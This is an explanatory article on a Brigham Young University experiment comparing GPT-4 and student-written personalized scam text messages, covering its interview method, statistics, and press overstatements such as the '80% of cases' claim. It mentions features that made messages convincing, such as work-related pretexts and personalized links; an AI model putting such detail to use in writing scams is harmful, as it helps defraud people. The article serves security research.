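# The Brigham Young University study of AI-written phishing messages

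## What BYU announced and where the study came from

The Brigham Young University study of AI-written phishing is a small experiment on scam text messages. For *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected personal details from volunteers, had both GPT-4 and university students write scam messages around those details, and asked 25 of the volunteers to rank the messages by how likely they would be to click. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that writes text on request. Brigham Young University (BYU), a private university in Provo, Utah, publicised the results in September 2026 in a release titled "Humans or AI: who (or what) can scam you more effectively?"

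Two Utah news outlets covered the release. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* appeared on 20 September, and the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) a day later. Both name Derek Hansen, a professor of cybersecurity, as the study's leader, and both quote Jerson Francia, a doctoral student and the paper's first author. The coverage reported that AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%, and that in 80% of cases AI matched or outperformed humans in getting a click. It also reported that participants could identify the true writer of a message only 52% of the time, which Francia told the Daily Herald was "basically a coin flip". However, in a study of 25 people, chance could plausibly produce a gap between 28% and 21%, and the 80% claim does not appear in the journal article.

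According to KSL, the university said that people are 2.3 times more likely to click on a message that mentions a coworker than on one from a generic organization. The journal article does not contain this comparison either. The researchers sorted the messages into job, hobby and social media topics, and did not separate those that mentioned a coworker from the rest.

Hansen spoke to KSL mostly about effort, saying that AI cuts the time it takes to write a personalized scam and so makes such scams more effective and more common. The claim about time is easier to defend than the headlines, and it depends on how long personalization used to take.

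### Phishing and the cost of personal detail

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link or give away information or money. It is a form of social engineering, which attacks a system through its users instead of its software. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people. Its success with any one person depends a good deal on luck, since people tend to fall for a story that fits something they already expect. Francia and colleagues give the example of a shopper waiting for a parcel who receives a false shipping update. The same message would immediately look odd to someone who hadn't ordered anything.

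In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient with personal details such as a job or a hobby, so the story is more likely to fit. Smishing is phishing by text message (SMS). The BYU messages were both spear phishing and smishing.

The information needed for a spear phishing message is often public, on company websites, LinkedIn profiles, social media accounts and staff directories. But somebody had to find it, read it and write a plausible message for each target. The BYU study gives a rough idea of how long the writing alone took, because the researchers gave students the personal details and asked for up to four messages in about 15 minutes. At that pace, a thousand messages would take more than sixty hours, before any research on the targets. Attackers therefore had good reason to reserve spear phishing for valuable targets, such as people who can authorise payments,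 and to send everybody else a generic message.

An LLM removes most of the time spent writing a phishing message, and other software can take over much of the research. In May 2024, Fredrik Heiding, Bruce Schneier and Arun Vishwanath argued in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, published on Schneier on Security, that a personalized message costs about as much as a mass email once an attacker automates every step. They therefore expected a vast increase in personalized messages.

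In the journal article, Francia and colleagues treat the scale of cheap message generation as part of the threat, even if no single AI-written message beats a human one. If they are right about the cost, AI only has to write about as well as a person to be useful to a criminal. The news coverage framed the study as a contest between human and machine, which is the less important question and one that a study of this size was poorly placed to settle.

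Researchers had experimented with machine-written phishing before 2023. Seymour and Tully trained a neural network on social media posts to write spear phishing messages, and Khan and colleagues used GPT-2, a much weaker ancestor of GPT-4. Both teams compared their output with human work, with mixed success. The BYU group found a gap in research on the newer models, and in particular on text messages, since most of the phishing literature deals with email.

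### From the messages of 2023 to the news of 2026

The students wrote their messages in BYU's winter semester of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT first appeared, and the researchers used a script to collect GPT-4's messages in parallel. Francia and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint (a paper released before a journal has reviewed it) on 18 June 2024 and posted a revised version on 19 March 2025. The *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy* received the manuscript on 16 June 2026, accepted it on 30 July and published it on 1 August.

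The main conclusion became weaker between the preprint and the journal article. In the June 2024 abstract, the researchers wrote that people most often perceived the LLM's messages as more convincing than the human ones. In the journal article, which used the same 25 interviews, they concluded that the study shows neither that GPT-4 did better nor that the two sources were equally good. They also disclosed that they had ranked their analyses by importance during revision and had not preregistered the ranking, meaning they had not put it on public record before seeing the data. This is common in pilot studies, but it is a reason to read any single favourable number from the project with some care.

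The September coverage is closer to the 2024 abstract than to the 2026 article. KSL said people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams than for human-written ones, and the Daily Herald wrote that AI often exceeded humans in deceptiveness. The email security company Paubox was more careful in its post *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages*. Paubox gives the margin of uncertainty around the click figures and says the study cannot establish whether AI-written or human-written messages performed better. It also notes that the trade site Help Net Security had covered the journal article on 7 August, six weeks before the Utah outlets.

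When BYU announced the study, the messages and the model that wrote them were more than three years old. Francia told KSL that the research was "just the latest to show how sophisticated the current state of AI is", which is hard to reconcile with a test of a model from early 2023. The researchers considered the model's age but decided against generating new messages with a current one, reasoning that this would test a different model and not reproduce the original condition.

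Later models may well do better than GPT-4, which roughly kept up with students in 2023, but the BYU data cannot show this. Recipients have changed too, since people in 2026 have seen far more AI-written text than people in 2023 had. Nobody has rerun the ranking with both a newer model and today's readers.

### Clicks and stated clicks

Each participant sat in an interview with twelve printed messages, ranked them from most to least tempting, and marked the point above which they would click. Saying that the messages "fooled" people 28% of the time wrongly suggests that people clicked on something. The Daily Herald went further and reported that the students sent their messages to the participants, but they sent none.

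The resulting percentage is a stated click rate, the share of messages that people said they would click, which Francia and colleagues call the intended click rate. Participants at BYU indicated that they would click by placing a sheet of paper above a marker on a table, and the researchers observed no real clicks. An ordinary click rate measures how often people actually follow a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. In their experiment with 101 participants, fully automated AI messages had a click-through rate of 54%, against 12% for a control group.

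BYU's 28% is also a share of messages, not people. It is 42 of the 150 GPT-4 messages that participants judged, and one trusting participant could account for several of those 42.

A stated click rate can be higher or lower than the real one. The printed messages came without a sender's number, a working link or the distractions of an ordinary day, so a person reading slowly at a table may notice a fraud they would have fallen for in a supermarket queue. But agreeing to "click" on paper carries no risk, so a participant may say yes to a message they would have ignored on a phone. Francia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the marked threshold predicts live clicking. This matters less for comparing two kinds of message that the same person judged at the same table, since some of the distortion should affect both alike. However, the 28% is almost no help in estimating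 how many people would fall for such texts in real life.

### Reading the numbers

Two statistical tools come up throughout phishing research, and one invented example can illustrate both. In it, 100 people receive message A and 30 click, while another 100 receive message B and 20 click. The observed click rate is 10 percentage points higher for A.

A different group of 200 people would have produced a different gap, perhaps 4 points or 15. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In the example, the interval runs from about 2 points in favour of B to about 22 points in favour of A. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference between the messages.

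Researchers often express this as a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two messages were equally tempting. Here it is about 0.10, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a p-value below 0.05.

This does not show that A and B are equally good, because the interval also includes a true lead of 20 points for A. Finding no reliable difference is not the same as finding that there is no difference, but news reports tend to confuse the two or leave out the uncertainty altogether. Testing more people would narrow the interval. With 1,000 recipients for each message and the same percentages, it would shrink to a lead for A of roughly 6 to 14 points.

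The odds ratio compares the same two groups by division instead of subtraction. The odds of a click are the number of people who clicked divided by the number who did not. For A that is 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and for B it is 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing A's odds by B's gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval here, from about 0.9 to 3.3, includes 1, just as the interval for the gap in points included zero.

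The click rate was 30% for A and 20% for B, so a click was 1.5 times as likely for A, although the odds ratio is 1.7. The two measures are nearly equal when clicks are rare and differ more as clicks become common, so a reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a ratio of click rates will overstate the effect. Researchers use odds ratios anyway because the standard statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes produce them directly.

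The example assumes that every answer comes from a different person, but at BYU each of the 25 participants judged twelve messages. A wary person will tend to refuse more of them than a trusting one, so the 300 judgments are not independent. The researchers therefore needed a model that accounts for which participant gave each answer.

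## How the BYU experiment was run

The twelve messages that each participant judged came from a procedure the researchers call the Threshold Ranking Approach for Personalized Deception, or TRAPD. Volunteers provide personal details, and a person or program writes deceptive messages using those details. The volunteers then rank the messages written for them, mark the point above which they would be deceived, and explain their ranking. In an optional last step, they label the messages. At BYU, they guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each one. Francia and colleagues present TRAPD as a general method that could also test personalized disinformation or scam phone calls, and they note that an earlier study of phishing training used a less formal version of it.

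### The volunteers

The researchers recruited volunteers by asking people they knew, putting up fliers in the university library, posting on their own social media accounts and writing to the email lists of university departments and neighbourhoods. They wanted a range of ages and jobs, not only students. The fliers led to an online survey in which volunteers gave their consent, sex and age group, and rated their own technical ability. Volunteers then gave details for the scam messages: their hobbies, where they lived, their occupation and workplace, and something from their home that they had recently posted about on social media. The researchers told them that they would later evaluate personalized messages in person, but not who or what would write the messages.

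Forty-one people completed the survey. The researchers invited all of them to an interview about a month later, and after several reminders 25 came. Fifteen of the 25 (60%) had some affiliation with the university and eight (32%) were students. The jobs in the group included librarian, software engineer, instructional designer and sales agent.

The participants were more varied than a class of undergraduates, but they were all within reach of one university. They had also all agreed to give personal details to strangers or acquaintances for a study, which the most guarded people would presumably refuse to do. The 16 who did not return may have differed from the 25 who did in ways that nobody can determine. The researchers found no significant differences in stated clicks between demographic groups, but with only 25 people divided by age, sex or job, they could have detected only a very large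 difference.

Francia and colleagues could not simply recruit replacements for the missing 16 people, because students had already written messages tailored to each person's workplace and hobbies, and these would not work for testing anyone else. The researchers concede that enlarging the sample would have meant redoing essentially the entire study.

### What the students and GPT-4 had to work with

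For each volunteer, the researchers prepared three short instructions, one about a hobby, one about work and one about the social media post. Each instruction was to write a text message that would get the recipient to follow a link, and it included a line or two describing that person. GPT-4 and the students received the same wording.

The experiment therefore compared only writing. Neither side could research the target, which might take most of a criminal's effort, and both knew only what the instruction contained. The instruction was also very basic, and the researchers think a better one would probably have improved GPT-4's messages.

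Ninety-nine undergraduates wrote the human set of messages, and a script collected GPT-4's replies for the AI set. Some of the students were in the university's cybersecurity program and others were honours students taking a course on deception. All had learned about phishing techniques and had practised writing phishing messages in class. The Daily Herald described them as trained in AI and wrongly gave the impression that they produced both sets.

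The students had 15 minutes of class time to write up to four messages, each for a different, randomly chosen volunteer, and they received extra credit for taking part. According to the researchers, they worked without chatting, and a few stayed past the 15 minutes to finish. They typed into a box roughly the size of an ordinary text message. GPT-4 did not use the box, and its messages were generally longer.

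The "humans" in the headlines were beginners with some training and little time. They knew more about phishing than most people do, but they had no money at stake and no earlier victims to learn from, and they received credit for taking part whether or not their messages fooled anyone. Francia and colleagues acknowledge that professional social engineers might have written better messages. They say better training could also have helped, since the students had not learned the V-triad, a set of rules for designing phishing messages that had worked well for human authors in an earlier experiment led by Heiding. The study does not show how GPT-4 compares with an experienced fraudster who can spend several hours on one target.

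### Screening the messages

The researchers wanted to show each volunteer two student messages and two GPT-4 messages on each of the three topics. For 41 volunteers, that required 246 messages from each source. The students and GPT-4 each produced more than that, but participants judged fewer after the 16 volunteers dropped out.

| Stage | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages written | 363 | 369 |
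| Messages prepared for interviews | 246 | 246 |
| Messages that participants judged | 150 | 150 |

The researchers needed two student messages for each of the 123 combinations of volunteer and topic, but they aimed for at least three because they expected some to be poor. They collected 363 messages, six short of the 369 this required. A review team that included two cybersecurity professors removed messages that were incomplete, did not ask the reader to click a link, or were obviously of low quality. Where more than two valid messages remained for a combination, the team picked two at random. The researchers also inserted a shortened web link wherever a student had left only a placeholder, which complicates the comparison with GPT-4.

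That left 117 student messages unused, about a third of the total. The researchers had about three messages for each combination and room for two, so about a third would have gone unused even if every student had written well. In the preprint, they do not separate the student messages that failed the review from the valid spares. Paubox reports that the researchers discarded roughly a third as "unusable", which makes the students sound much worse than the evidence allows. The researchers also dropped a third of GPT-4's messages. Their script collected three replies to each instruction, because GPT-4 answers the same request differently each time, and they discarded one at random.

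The review gave the students some advantage, because the team could reject a weak student message, while a weak GPT-4 message was as likely to be kept as a good one. The size of the advantage is unclear because the preprint is inconsistent. In their step-by-step description of the procedure, Francia and colleagues write that they chose between valid messages at random, but in the limitations section they write that they kept the two most convincing of three. If the second account is right, the experiment compared GPT-4's random output with the students' best messages. The first account is more likely, because it appears where the procedure is described in detail.

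Other figures differ between versions of the paper, which give 24, 25 or 28 participants and 297 or 363 student messages. The journal article uses 25 and 363, which are consistent with the rest of the study. Twenty-five people judging twelve messages each make the 300 judgments in the analysis, and 363 is much closer than 297 to the 369 messages that the researchers needed to have three per combination.

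Francia and colleagues' preprint does not give the exact version of GPT-4 that their script called. Another team working from the preprint could therefore give GPT-4 the same instructions and not know whether it was repeating the experiment.

### The interview

Each participant received 12 sheets of paper, each with one message printed inside a picture of a phone. The researchers had planned to use 16 messages but cut the number to 12 after a trial run. Participants took about 10 to 15 minutes to sort the 12 messages, and the researchers advise against using more.

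When the researchers asked participants to rank the sheets and place the marker, they did not say outright that the messages were phishing. Many participants may well have guessed, though, because they had filled in a survey about their lives so that someone could write them personalized messages.

The order and the marker measure different things. The positions from 1 to 12 always average 6.5, so if GPT-4's six messages average 6 for a participant, the students' six must average 7. Even a person who would never click on anything produces a complete ranking, so the order shows which source was more tempting but not whether either was tempting.

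The marker shows which messages a participant said they would click on. Placing it below the third sheet means three stated clicks and nine refusals. Across all 25 people, 74 of the 300 messages were above the marker, about three per person. Five participants said they would click on nothing. Their rankings still help to compare GPT-4 with the students, but their markers show no difference between the two, because they refused every message from both. The comparison of stated click rates therefore relies on at most 20 people.

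Every participant saw messages from both GPT-4 and the students, which was sensible for such a small study. If 13 people had judged only GPT-4's messages and 12 only the students', a few unusually trusting people in one group could have decided the result. In the BYU experiment, a trusting participant could accept messages from either source. Each source also contributed two messages on each topic, so neither had the advantage of more messages about work, the topic participants found most convincing.

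With the sheets still on the table, the researchers asked participants why the top messages were tempting and why others ranked at the bottom. They encouraged participants to point to particular messages, recorded the conversation and photographed the layout. They then revealed that an AI had written one or more of the messages, without hinting that the number was six of twelve, and asked participants to mark which ones. Waiting until then kept any prejudice about AI writing from affecting the rankings, at least for participants who had not already suspected that AI was involved. Participants could ask for the answers at the end.

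### Why nobody sent the messages

Researchers can also test phishing messages by sending them and counting the clicks, as *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) did with 7,700 participants. For spear phishing, this makes consent difficult. Asking permission to build a scam from someone's job and hobbies warns that person to expect one, but not asking means using their private life to deceive them. TRAPD keeps consent but loses the element of surprise. An ethics board approved the BYU study, and no participant faced an actual attack.

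The design also lets researchers collect participants' reasons, which are hard to get from a field experiment. A record of clicks doesn't show why a person clicked, and someone who received only one message cannot compare it with eleven others. Francia and colleagues argue that people give more accurate reasons when the message is in front of them. They also think participants learn from seeing which tricks work on them.

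In exchange, the researchers had to rely on what people said about themselves. Someone who realises that the messages are scams may not want to admit to a researcher, in person, that one of them would have worked. Francia and colleagues accept that this could have lowered the numbers, but they make two points in reply. First, 80% of participants admitted they would click on at least one message, though embarrassment may still have led them to admit to two messages instead of four. Second, people who had called themselves good at spotting phishing, in the survey a month earlier, said they would fall for fewer messages. This is weaker support, because people who think they are hard to fool have a reason to answer that way whether or not it is true.

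None of the sheets showed a sender's number, because the researchers wanted to test the content alone. Yet 17 of the 25 participants gave something about the sender as a reason for suspicion, and some wanted to know how the sender had got their number. Francia and colleagues argue that leaving out such cues might change how many people would click, but is unlikely to change the ranking of the messages. That would be true if an unfamiliar number made every message equally less convincing, which seems doubtful. People expect delivery companies and shops to text from numbers they don't recognise, but an unfamiliar number would make a message supposedly from their boss more suspicious, since they probably have the boss's number saved. The messages about work may therefore have gained the most from the missing number.

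Interview participants were also in no hurry, spending about a minute per message with all twelve in view. The researchers consider it a benefit that participants could notice patterns across messages, and it is useful for collecting explanations. But someone who has just read several suspicious offers is better prepared for the next one than someone who gets a single scam between two texts from friends.

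The twelve messages also included no genuine ones. A participant who refused all of them may have been good at recognising fraud, or may never click on links in texts, even real ones from a bank or a doctor. A low stated click rate therefore does not show that someone can tell a scam from a legitimate message.

The researchers' general answer to these objections is that they trust TRAPD more to find differences between messages than to estimate how many people would click. That is fair for distortions that affect both sources alike, but it does not address differences that the experiment itself created between the two sets of messages. A review team removed weak messages only from the students' set, only the students had a box that suggested a length, and most of the links that the researchers had to supply went into the students' messages.

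## Whether GPT-4 wrote more convincing messages than the students

Participants placed 42 of GPT-4's 150 messages above the marker and 32 of the students' 150, a difference of ten messages. News coverage reported these results as 28% and 21%.

| Author | Would click | Would not click | Stated click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42 | 108 | 28.0% |
| Students | 32 | 118 | 21.3% |

Every participant judged six messages from GPT-4 and six from the students. If the two sets had been equally tempting, each would have received about 37 of the 74 stated clicks. GPT-4's messages received 42.

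The odds of a stated click were 42 to 108 (0.39) for GPT-4 and 32 to 118 (0.27) for the students, an odds ratio of 1.43. Francia and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 2.45 and a p-value of 0.182. The data are therefore compatible with GPT-4's odds being anywhere from 15% lower than the students' to almost two and a half times as high. GPT-4's stated click rate was 6.7 percentage points higher, and Paubox reports that the journal article's interval for this gap runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's.

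In the preprint, the researchers describe the odds ratio of 1.43 as a 43% increase in the likelihood of clicking. This overstates the difference, because the odds of clicking were 43% higher but the click rate was only 31% higher (28.0% divided by 21.3%).

### The order of the sheets

The rankings show even less of a difference. Position 1 was the most tempting, and GPT-4's messages had an average position of 6.41, against 6.58 for the students' (p = 0.665). This gap means that a randomly chosen GPT-4 message would rank as more tempting than a randomly chosen student message from the same participant's table about 51% of the time.

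Francia and colleagues checked this result with a permutation test, which does not require the ranks to follow a bell curve. The test randomly shuffles the labels "GPT-4" and "student" among the ranked messages many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. Shuffling produces a gap of 0.17 positions or more about two times in three.

The click rates and the average positions can differ like this because an average counts every position equally. A message that moves from fourth to third may cross the marker and become a stated click while hardly changing the average. The average also depends on whether a message came ninth or tenth, which makes no difference to a criminal if the participant would have ignored both. The click rate is closer to what matters in a real attack, but it loses some information by reducing twelve positions to a yes or no.

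### Twelve answers from one person

The simplest way to analyse the table above is to treat it as 300 separate yes-or-no answers. The published interval and p-value come from a logistic regression, the standard model for such answers, and calculating them directly from the table's four counts gives almost exactly the same figures. However, the 300 answers came from 25 people, and answers from the same person tend to be similar.

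Participants in the BYU study accepted about a quarter of all messages. If each answer were independent, a participant would have about a 3% chance of refusing all twelve. Fewer than one of the 25 participants would be expected to do so, but five did. Their 60 refusals mostly reflect how cautious those five people were and provide little evidence about the messages.

Statisticians handle this with a mixed-effects model. For the BYU data, it has roughly this form:

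log-odds of a stated click = a + b × (1 if GPT-4 wrote the message, 0 if a student did) + u + v

The term *a* sets the general level of clicking, and *b* is GPT-4's advantage, which exponentiating turns into an odds ratio. The term *u* is higher for trusting participants and lower for wary ones, and the model estimates from the data how widely people vary. The term *v* accounts for differences between authors in the same way, since one student could write up to four messages and a talented student might have written several good ones. With these terms included, *b* depends mainly on whether the same person was more willing to click on GPT-4's messages than on the students'.

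Francia and colleagues got much the same result with this model as with the simpler one, and found more variation between participants than between message authors. The agreement is unsurprising, because everyone saw six messages from each source, which had already removed most of the difference between trusting and wary people from the comparison.

The overlap between answers is a bigger problem for the 28% as an estimate in its own right. If each person's answers had a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, the 300 judgments would contain about as much information on how often people click as 143 independent ones. If each person gave the same answer to all twelve messages, the judgments would contain only as much information as 25 independent ones.

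The statistical model also cannot correct for the study's use of a single AI author. Ninety-nine students wrote the human messages, so the data give some idea of how much students differ. GPT-4 wrote all the others from one form of instruction. A different AI model, or GPT-4 with a better instruction, might have done better or worse by more than 6.7 points, and the size of that difference cannot be estimated from the 300 judgments.

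### What the Bayesian analysis adds

The researchers used Bayesian statistics to estimate the probability that GPT-4 was better. A p-value does not measure that probability, so a p-value of 0.182 does not mean there was an 18% chance that GPT-4 was no better. Bayesian statistics combines the data with a prior, a statement of which answers were plausible before anyone saw the data.

The study used a horseshoe prior on the logarithm of the odds ratio. This prior puts most of its weight close to zero, where the odds ratio is 1 and there is no difference, but some on very large effects in either direction. It therefore pulls weakly supported estimates strongly towards no difference and leaves strongly supported ones nearly unchanged. This is a reasonable choice for a small study, because chance often exaggerates the differences that small studies find.

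The BYU evidence was weak, so the prior lowered the estimated odds ratio considerably, from 1.43 to an average of 1.22, with a median of 1.16 and a 95% range of 0.86 to 2.05. If the students' true click rate was 21.3%, an odds ratio of 1.16 would put GPT-4's at about 24%, less than three points higher.

The horseshoe prior is symmetric, so the analysis began with even chances that either source was better. After seeing the data, Francia and colleagues found a posterior probability of 80.3% that GPT-4's odds of getting a click were higher than the students'. That figure includes any advantage, however small. The probability that GPT-4's odds were more than 1.5 times as high was only 19.9%, so a large advantage was unlikely.

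The 80.3% depends on the researchers' prior, which was more cautious than a flat one. A flat prior, which favours no value of the odds ratio over any other, would give about 91% from the same click counts. But the researchers applied their prior to clicks, which favoured GPT-4 more than their other measure, the rankings. With a flat prior, the rankings would give only about 67% for GPT-4, and a prior that pulls the estimate towards zero would give less.

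This is consistent with the p-value. With a flat prior, a result that just reaches statistical significance corresponds to a probability of about 97.5% that the effect is in the observed direction. A probability of 80% or 90% is some evidence, but a researcher who announced a winner whenever the probability reached 80% would be wrong about one time in five.

### How a probability became "80% of cases"

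In their discussion, Francia and colleagues describe the preprint's 80.3% figure as an 80% probability that GPT-4 is at least as good as humans at getting a click on a scam link. The news reports appear to have turned that probability into a frequency. KSL wrote that "in 80% of cases, AI matched or outperformed humans", which readers will naturally take to mean that AI messages did at least as well as human ones in four out of five comparisons, but the preprint contains no such count.

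The BYU researchers were 80% confident that GPT-4 had some advantage over the students, but the rankings suggest that its messages beat the students' in only about 51% of direct comparisons. Similarly, someone can be 80% sure that a coin slightly favors heads and still expect it to land heads only 51 times in 100.

A real count could also have come to 80% by coincidence. If someone at BYU counted how many of the 25 participants accepted at least as many GPT-4 messages as student messages, the five who refused everything and everyone who accepted two from each source would count as cases where AI "matched" humans. Even if there were no difference between the sources, such a count would come out well above half for both GPT-4 and the students. No version of the paper mentions such a count, so the posterior probability is the likelier source.

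It is harder to say who changed the probability to a frequency. The journal article does not contain the claim, and the preprint correctly gives the figure as a probability, so the frequency must have appeared somewhere between the researchers and the press. A day after KSL's report, the Daily Herald paraphrased Francia as saying that AI did the same or better "around 80% of the time". Both outlets also use the phrase "generating a click", which is close to one in the preprint. The shared wording suggests that both reporters got the claim from BYU, but it does not show whether the claim began in the university's release or in a conversation with a researcher.

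The 80% claim appears in the main text of KSL's article, which KSL describes as solely human-written, so it probably didn't originate with a language model. The "key takeaways" at the top of the article, which KSL discloses were written with help from language models, repeat the claim.

### How many participants a firm answer would need

Francia and colleagues had too few participants to detect a gap of 6.7 points reliably. A standard formula gives the number of judgments needed for each source, if the true click rates are p₁ and p₂:

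n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of reaching that threshold if the gap is real, which is the usual standard for planning a study. With click rates of 28% and 21.3%, the formula becomes 7.84 × 0.369 ÷ 0.00444, or about 652 judgments for each source. Each participant judges six messages from each source, so the study would need about 109 people.

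The journal's figure, according to Paubox, is roughly 100 completed participants. That is reasonably close to the formula's estimate, given that the formula treats all judgments as independent. Having each person judge messages from different sources removes some of the noise and reduces the number needed. The number rises if people differ in which kind of writing tempts them.

With 25 people, the experiment had only about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant result if GPT-4's true lead was 6.7 points. An 80% chance, the usual standard, would have required a true lead of about 14 points, with GPT-4 at roughly 36%. The 25 people were enough to show that messages about work did better than those on other topics, because that gap was about 20 points.

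Even 100 participants may be too few. The calculation assumes that the true gap equals the observed one, which is uncertain because the study was small. If the true gap is closer to the Bayesian median, with GPT-4 at about 24%, the same formula gives a required sample of almost 700 people.

A study with 100 completed interviews would be laborious. It would need about 164 volunteers, since 61% of volunteers in the BYU study came back for the interview. If students wrote three messages on each of three topics for every volunteer, they would write nearly 1,500 messages, which would take about 400 students at the rate the BYU students wrote. Francia and colleagues point out that a comparison between two AI models, or two instructions, would be far easier to enlarge. Participants could give their details, receive messages and rank them in a single online session, with no wait for human writers.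 That comparison would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether GPT-4 writes more convincing messages than students.

### Links and other imbalances

A larger sample would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. It would not correct for any differences between the two sets of messages that are unrelated to how well they were written, and the links are the clearest example of such a difference.

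Francia and colleagues report that 71% of the human authors left a placeholder such as "url" instead of writing a web address. Only one GPT-4 message had this problem. The researchers added shortened links from TinyURL, which hide the address they lead to. In the interviews, ten of the 25 participants said that shortened links made them suspicious. One said that the TinyURL addresses they had seen before had turned out to be fake or strange.

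The students also lost the chance to persuade people with a good link. Sixteen participants mentioned something about a link that made a message convincing. One, deciding whether to rank a message first or second, said its .edu address was the main attraction. Another almost believed a message because the link contained his name. A generic shortened link shows neither a .edu address nor the recipient's name. The researchers list the URL in their limitations section among the cues they left out to test the content alone, which is hard to reconcile with so many participants discussing the links on their sheets.

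A small handicap to the students' messages would be enough to produce the whole result. If the 71% also applies to the messages that participants judged, the researchers supplied the link in about 106 of the students' 150. Ten more stated clicks among those 106 would have brought the students level with GPT-4.

The handicap may have been smaller than it looks. GPT-4 sometimes wrote shortened links too, as in the sample message printed in the preprint, and one participant named such links as a sign of AI writing. The preprint does not report how many of GPT-4's messages had them. The students' missing links are also not entirely an accident of the experiment, since the instruction asked for a message with a believable link and most students did not supply one. Strictly judged, they could be said to have failed part of the task. But a student who typed "url" in a classroom exercise probably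 assumed that someone else would add the link, and a criminal would not send the message in that state.

Because the messages were printed on paper, the links GPT-4 invented did not have to work. A real attacker needs a link to a page they control, which rules out many of the addresses people trust most. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from links that no attacker could have used.

The researchers had the data to test whether modified links affected stated clicks, but the preprint reports no such analysis. They recorded which messages had modified links and tested whether the modification helped participants guess the author. Comparing GPT-4 with the students would be difficult, because nearly all the modified links were in one group's messages. Comparing student messages that kept their original links with those that had supplied ones would be more informative, although students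 who took the trouble to write a link may have been better writers in general. For future studies, Francia and colleagues suggest putting the same link in every message or requiring human authors to write a full address.

The screening favoured the students. If all 117 unused student messages would have failed with every participant, the students' stated click rate without screening would have been about 14% instead of 21%. That assumption is extreme, since many of the 117 were probably valid spares. Still, the screening could have reduced GPT-4's lead by up to seven points, about as much as the links could have increased it.

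The students' time limit and GPT-4's basic instruction are a different sort of imbalance, because the comparison was between students working under that limit and GPT-4 working from that instruction. Two-thirds of GPT-4's messages contained emojis, which six participants said made a message less credible. It is fair to count the emojis against GPT-4, because they are part of how it wrote from that instruction.

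Paubox sensibly concludes that GPT-4 did about as well with one short template filled in from a survey as trained students did with a review team, despite the difference in effort. That is true whichever side was slightly ahead.

The links and the screening affect the gap between the two click rates in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out exactly, and either effect could be as large as the gap itself. A study of a thousand people using messages prepared in the same way would measure the gap precisely, but it would not show how much of it came from the writing.

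### Two readings of the same result

In the preprint, Francia and colleagues take the data to show that GPT-4 was probably at least as good as the students. They write that AI "generally outperformed humans" and that the difference was not statistically significant "in part due to the relatively low sample size". At one point they make the stronger claim that AI is likely better than humans at creating highly personalized phishing messages. A gap of 6.7 points would be significant in a large enough study, but the remark about sample size assumes that the gap would remain. More participants could just as well have shown that it was mostly due to chance.

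The BYU researchers have some support from outside their own data. The preprint cites Zhang and Gosline, who found that people rated GPT-4's advertising content above that of professionals, and Nisbett and Spaiser, who found that the older GPT-3 generally made more convincing moral appeals for climate action than people did. Readers who already expected language models to write persuasively will need less evidence from BYU. But the preprint also cites an earlier phishing experiment by Heiding's team in which trained human authors did better than GPT-4 working alone.

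In the journal article, the researchers claim neither a lead for GPT-4 nor a tie, and this stricter reading is the better summary of the experiment. To show that two sources are equally good, researchers first have to decide how small a difference is too small to matter, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If they chose five points as the limit, they would need a little over 200 participants, even if there were truly no difference. The BYU interval extends to 16 points in GPT-4's favour, so it doesn't rule out differences far larger than five points.

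But the stricter reading leaves out how lopsided the interval is. It extends 16 points in GPT-4's favor and only three in the students', so GPT-4 could have been much better than the students, but hardly much worse. A trial designed to show that a cheap treatment is not noticeably worse than an expensive one uses the same end of the interval, the one that limits how much better the students could have been. Such a trial has to fix in advance how much worse would be acceptable, though, and Francia and colleagues set no such limit in the preprint. The supplied links may also have favored GPT-4, which would make the three-point limit too low.

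With those reservations, the lower end of the interval matters more to the threat than the upper end, because cheap messages can be dangerous even if they are slightly worse. The BYU data suggest that GPT-4 is unlikely to do more than a few points worse than these students. The later experiment by Heiding and colleagues is better evidence about skilled writers. In that experiment, human experts and fully automated AI had the same click-through rate, 54%.

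## What made messages convincing, and whether people could tell who wrote them

In the BYU study, the topic of a message mattered more than who wrote it. Each participant judged four messages about work, four about a hobby and four about something they had posted on social media, for a total of 100 messages on each topic.

| Topic | Would click | Average position (1 = most tempting) |
|---|---|---|
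| Job | 38 of 100 | 5.71 |
| Hobby | 19 of 100 | 6.66 |
| Social media | 17 of 100 | 7.13 |

If topic had no effect, chance would produce differences in clicks this large in fewer than one study in a thousand (p = 0.0009). Francia and colleagues write that messages about work drew the most clicks, both among those written by GPT-4 and among those written by students. According to Paubox, this was the only comparison in the journal article that remained statistically significant after adjustment.

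The researchers also compared the topics in pairs. The odds that someone said they would click were 2.6 times as high for work as for hobbies (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6) and 3.0 times as high for work as for social media (1.4 to 6.6). The preprint reports these odds ratios as logarithms, 0.96 and 1.10. Hobbies and social media did not differ reliably. The intervals are about a fifth wider than the standard formula would give, which suggests that the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

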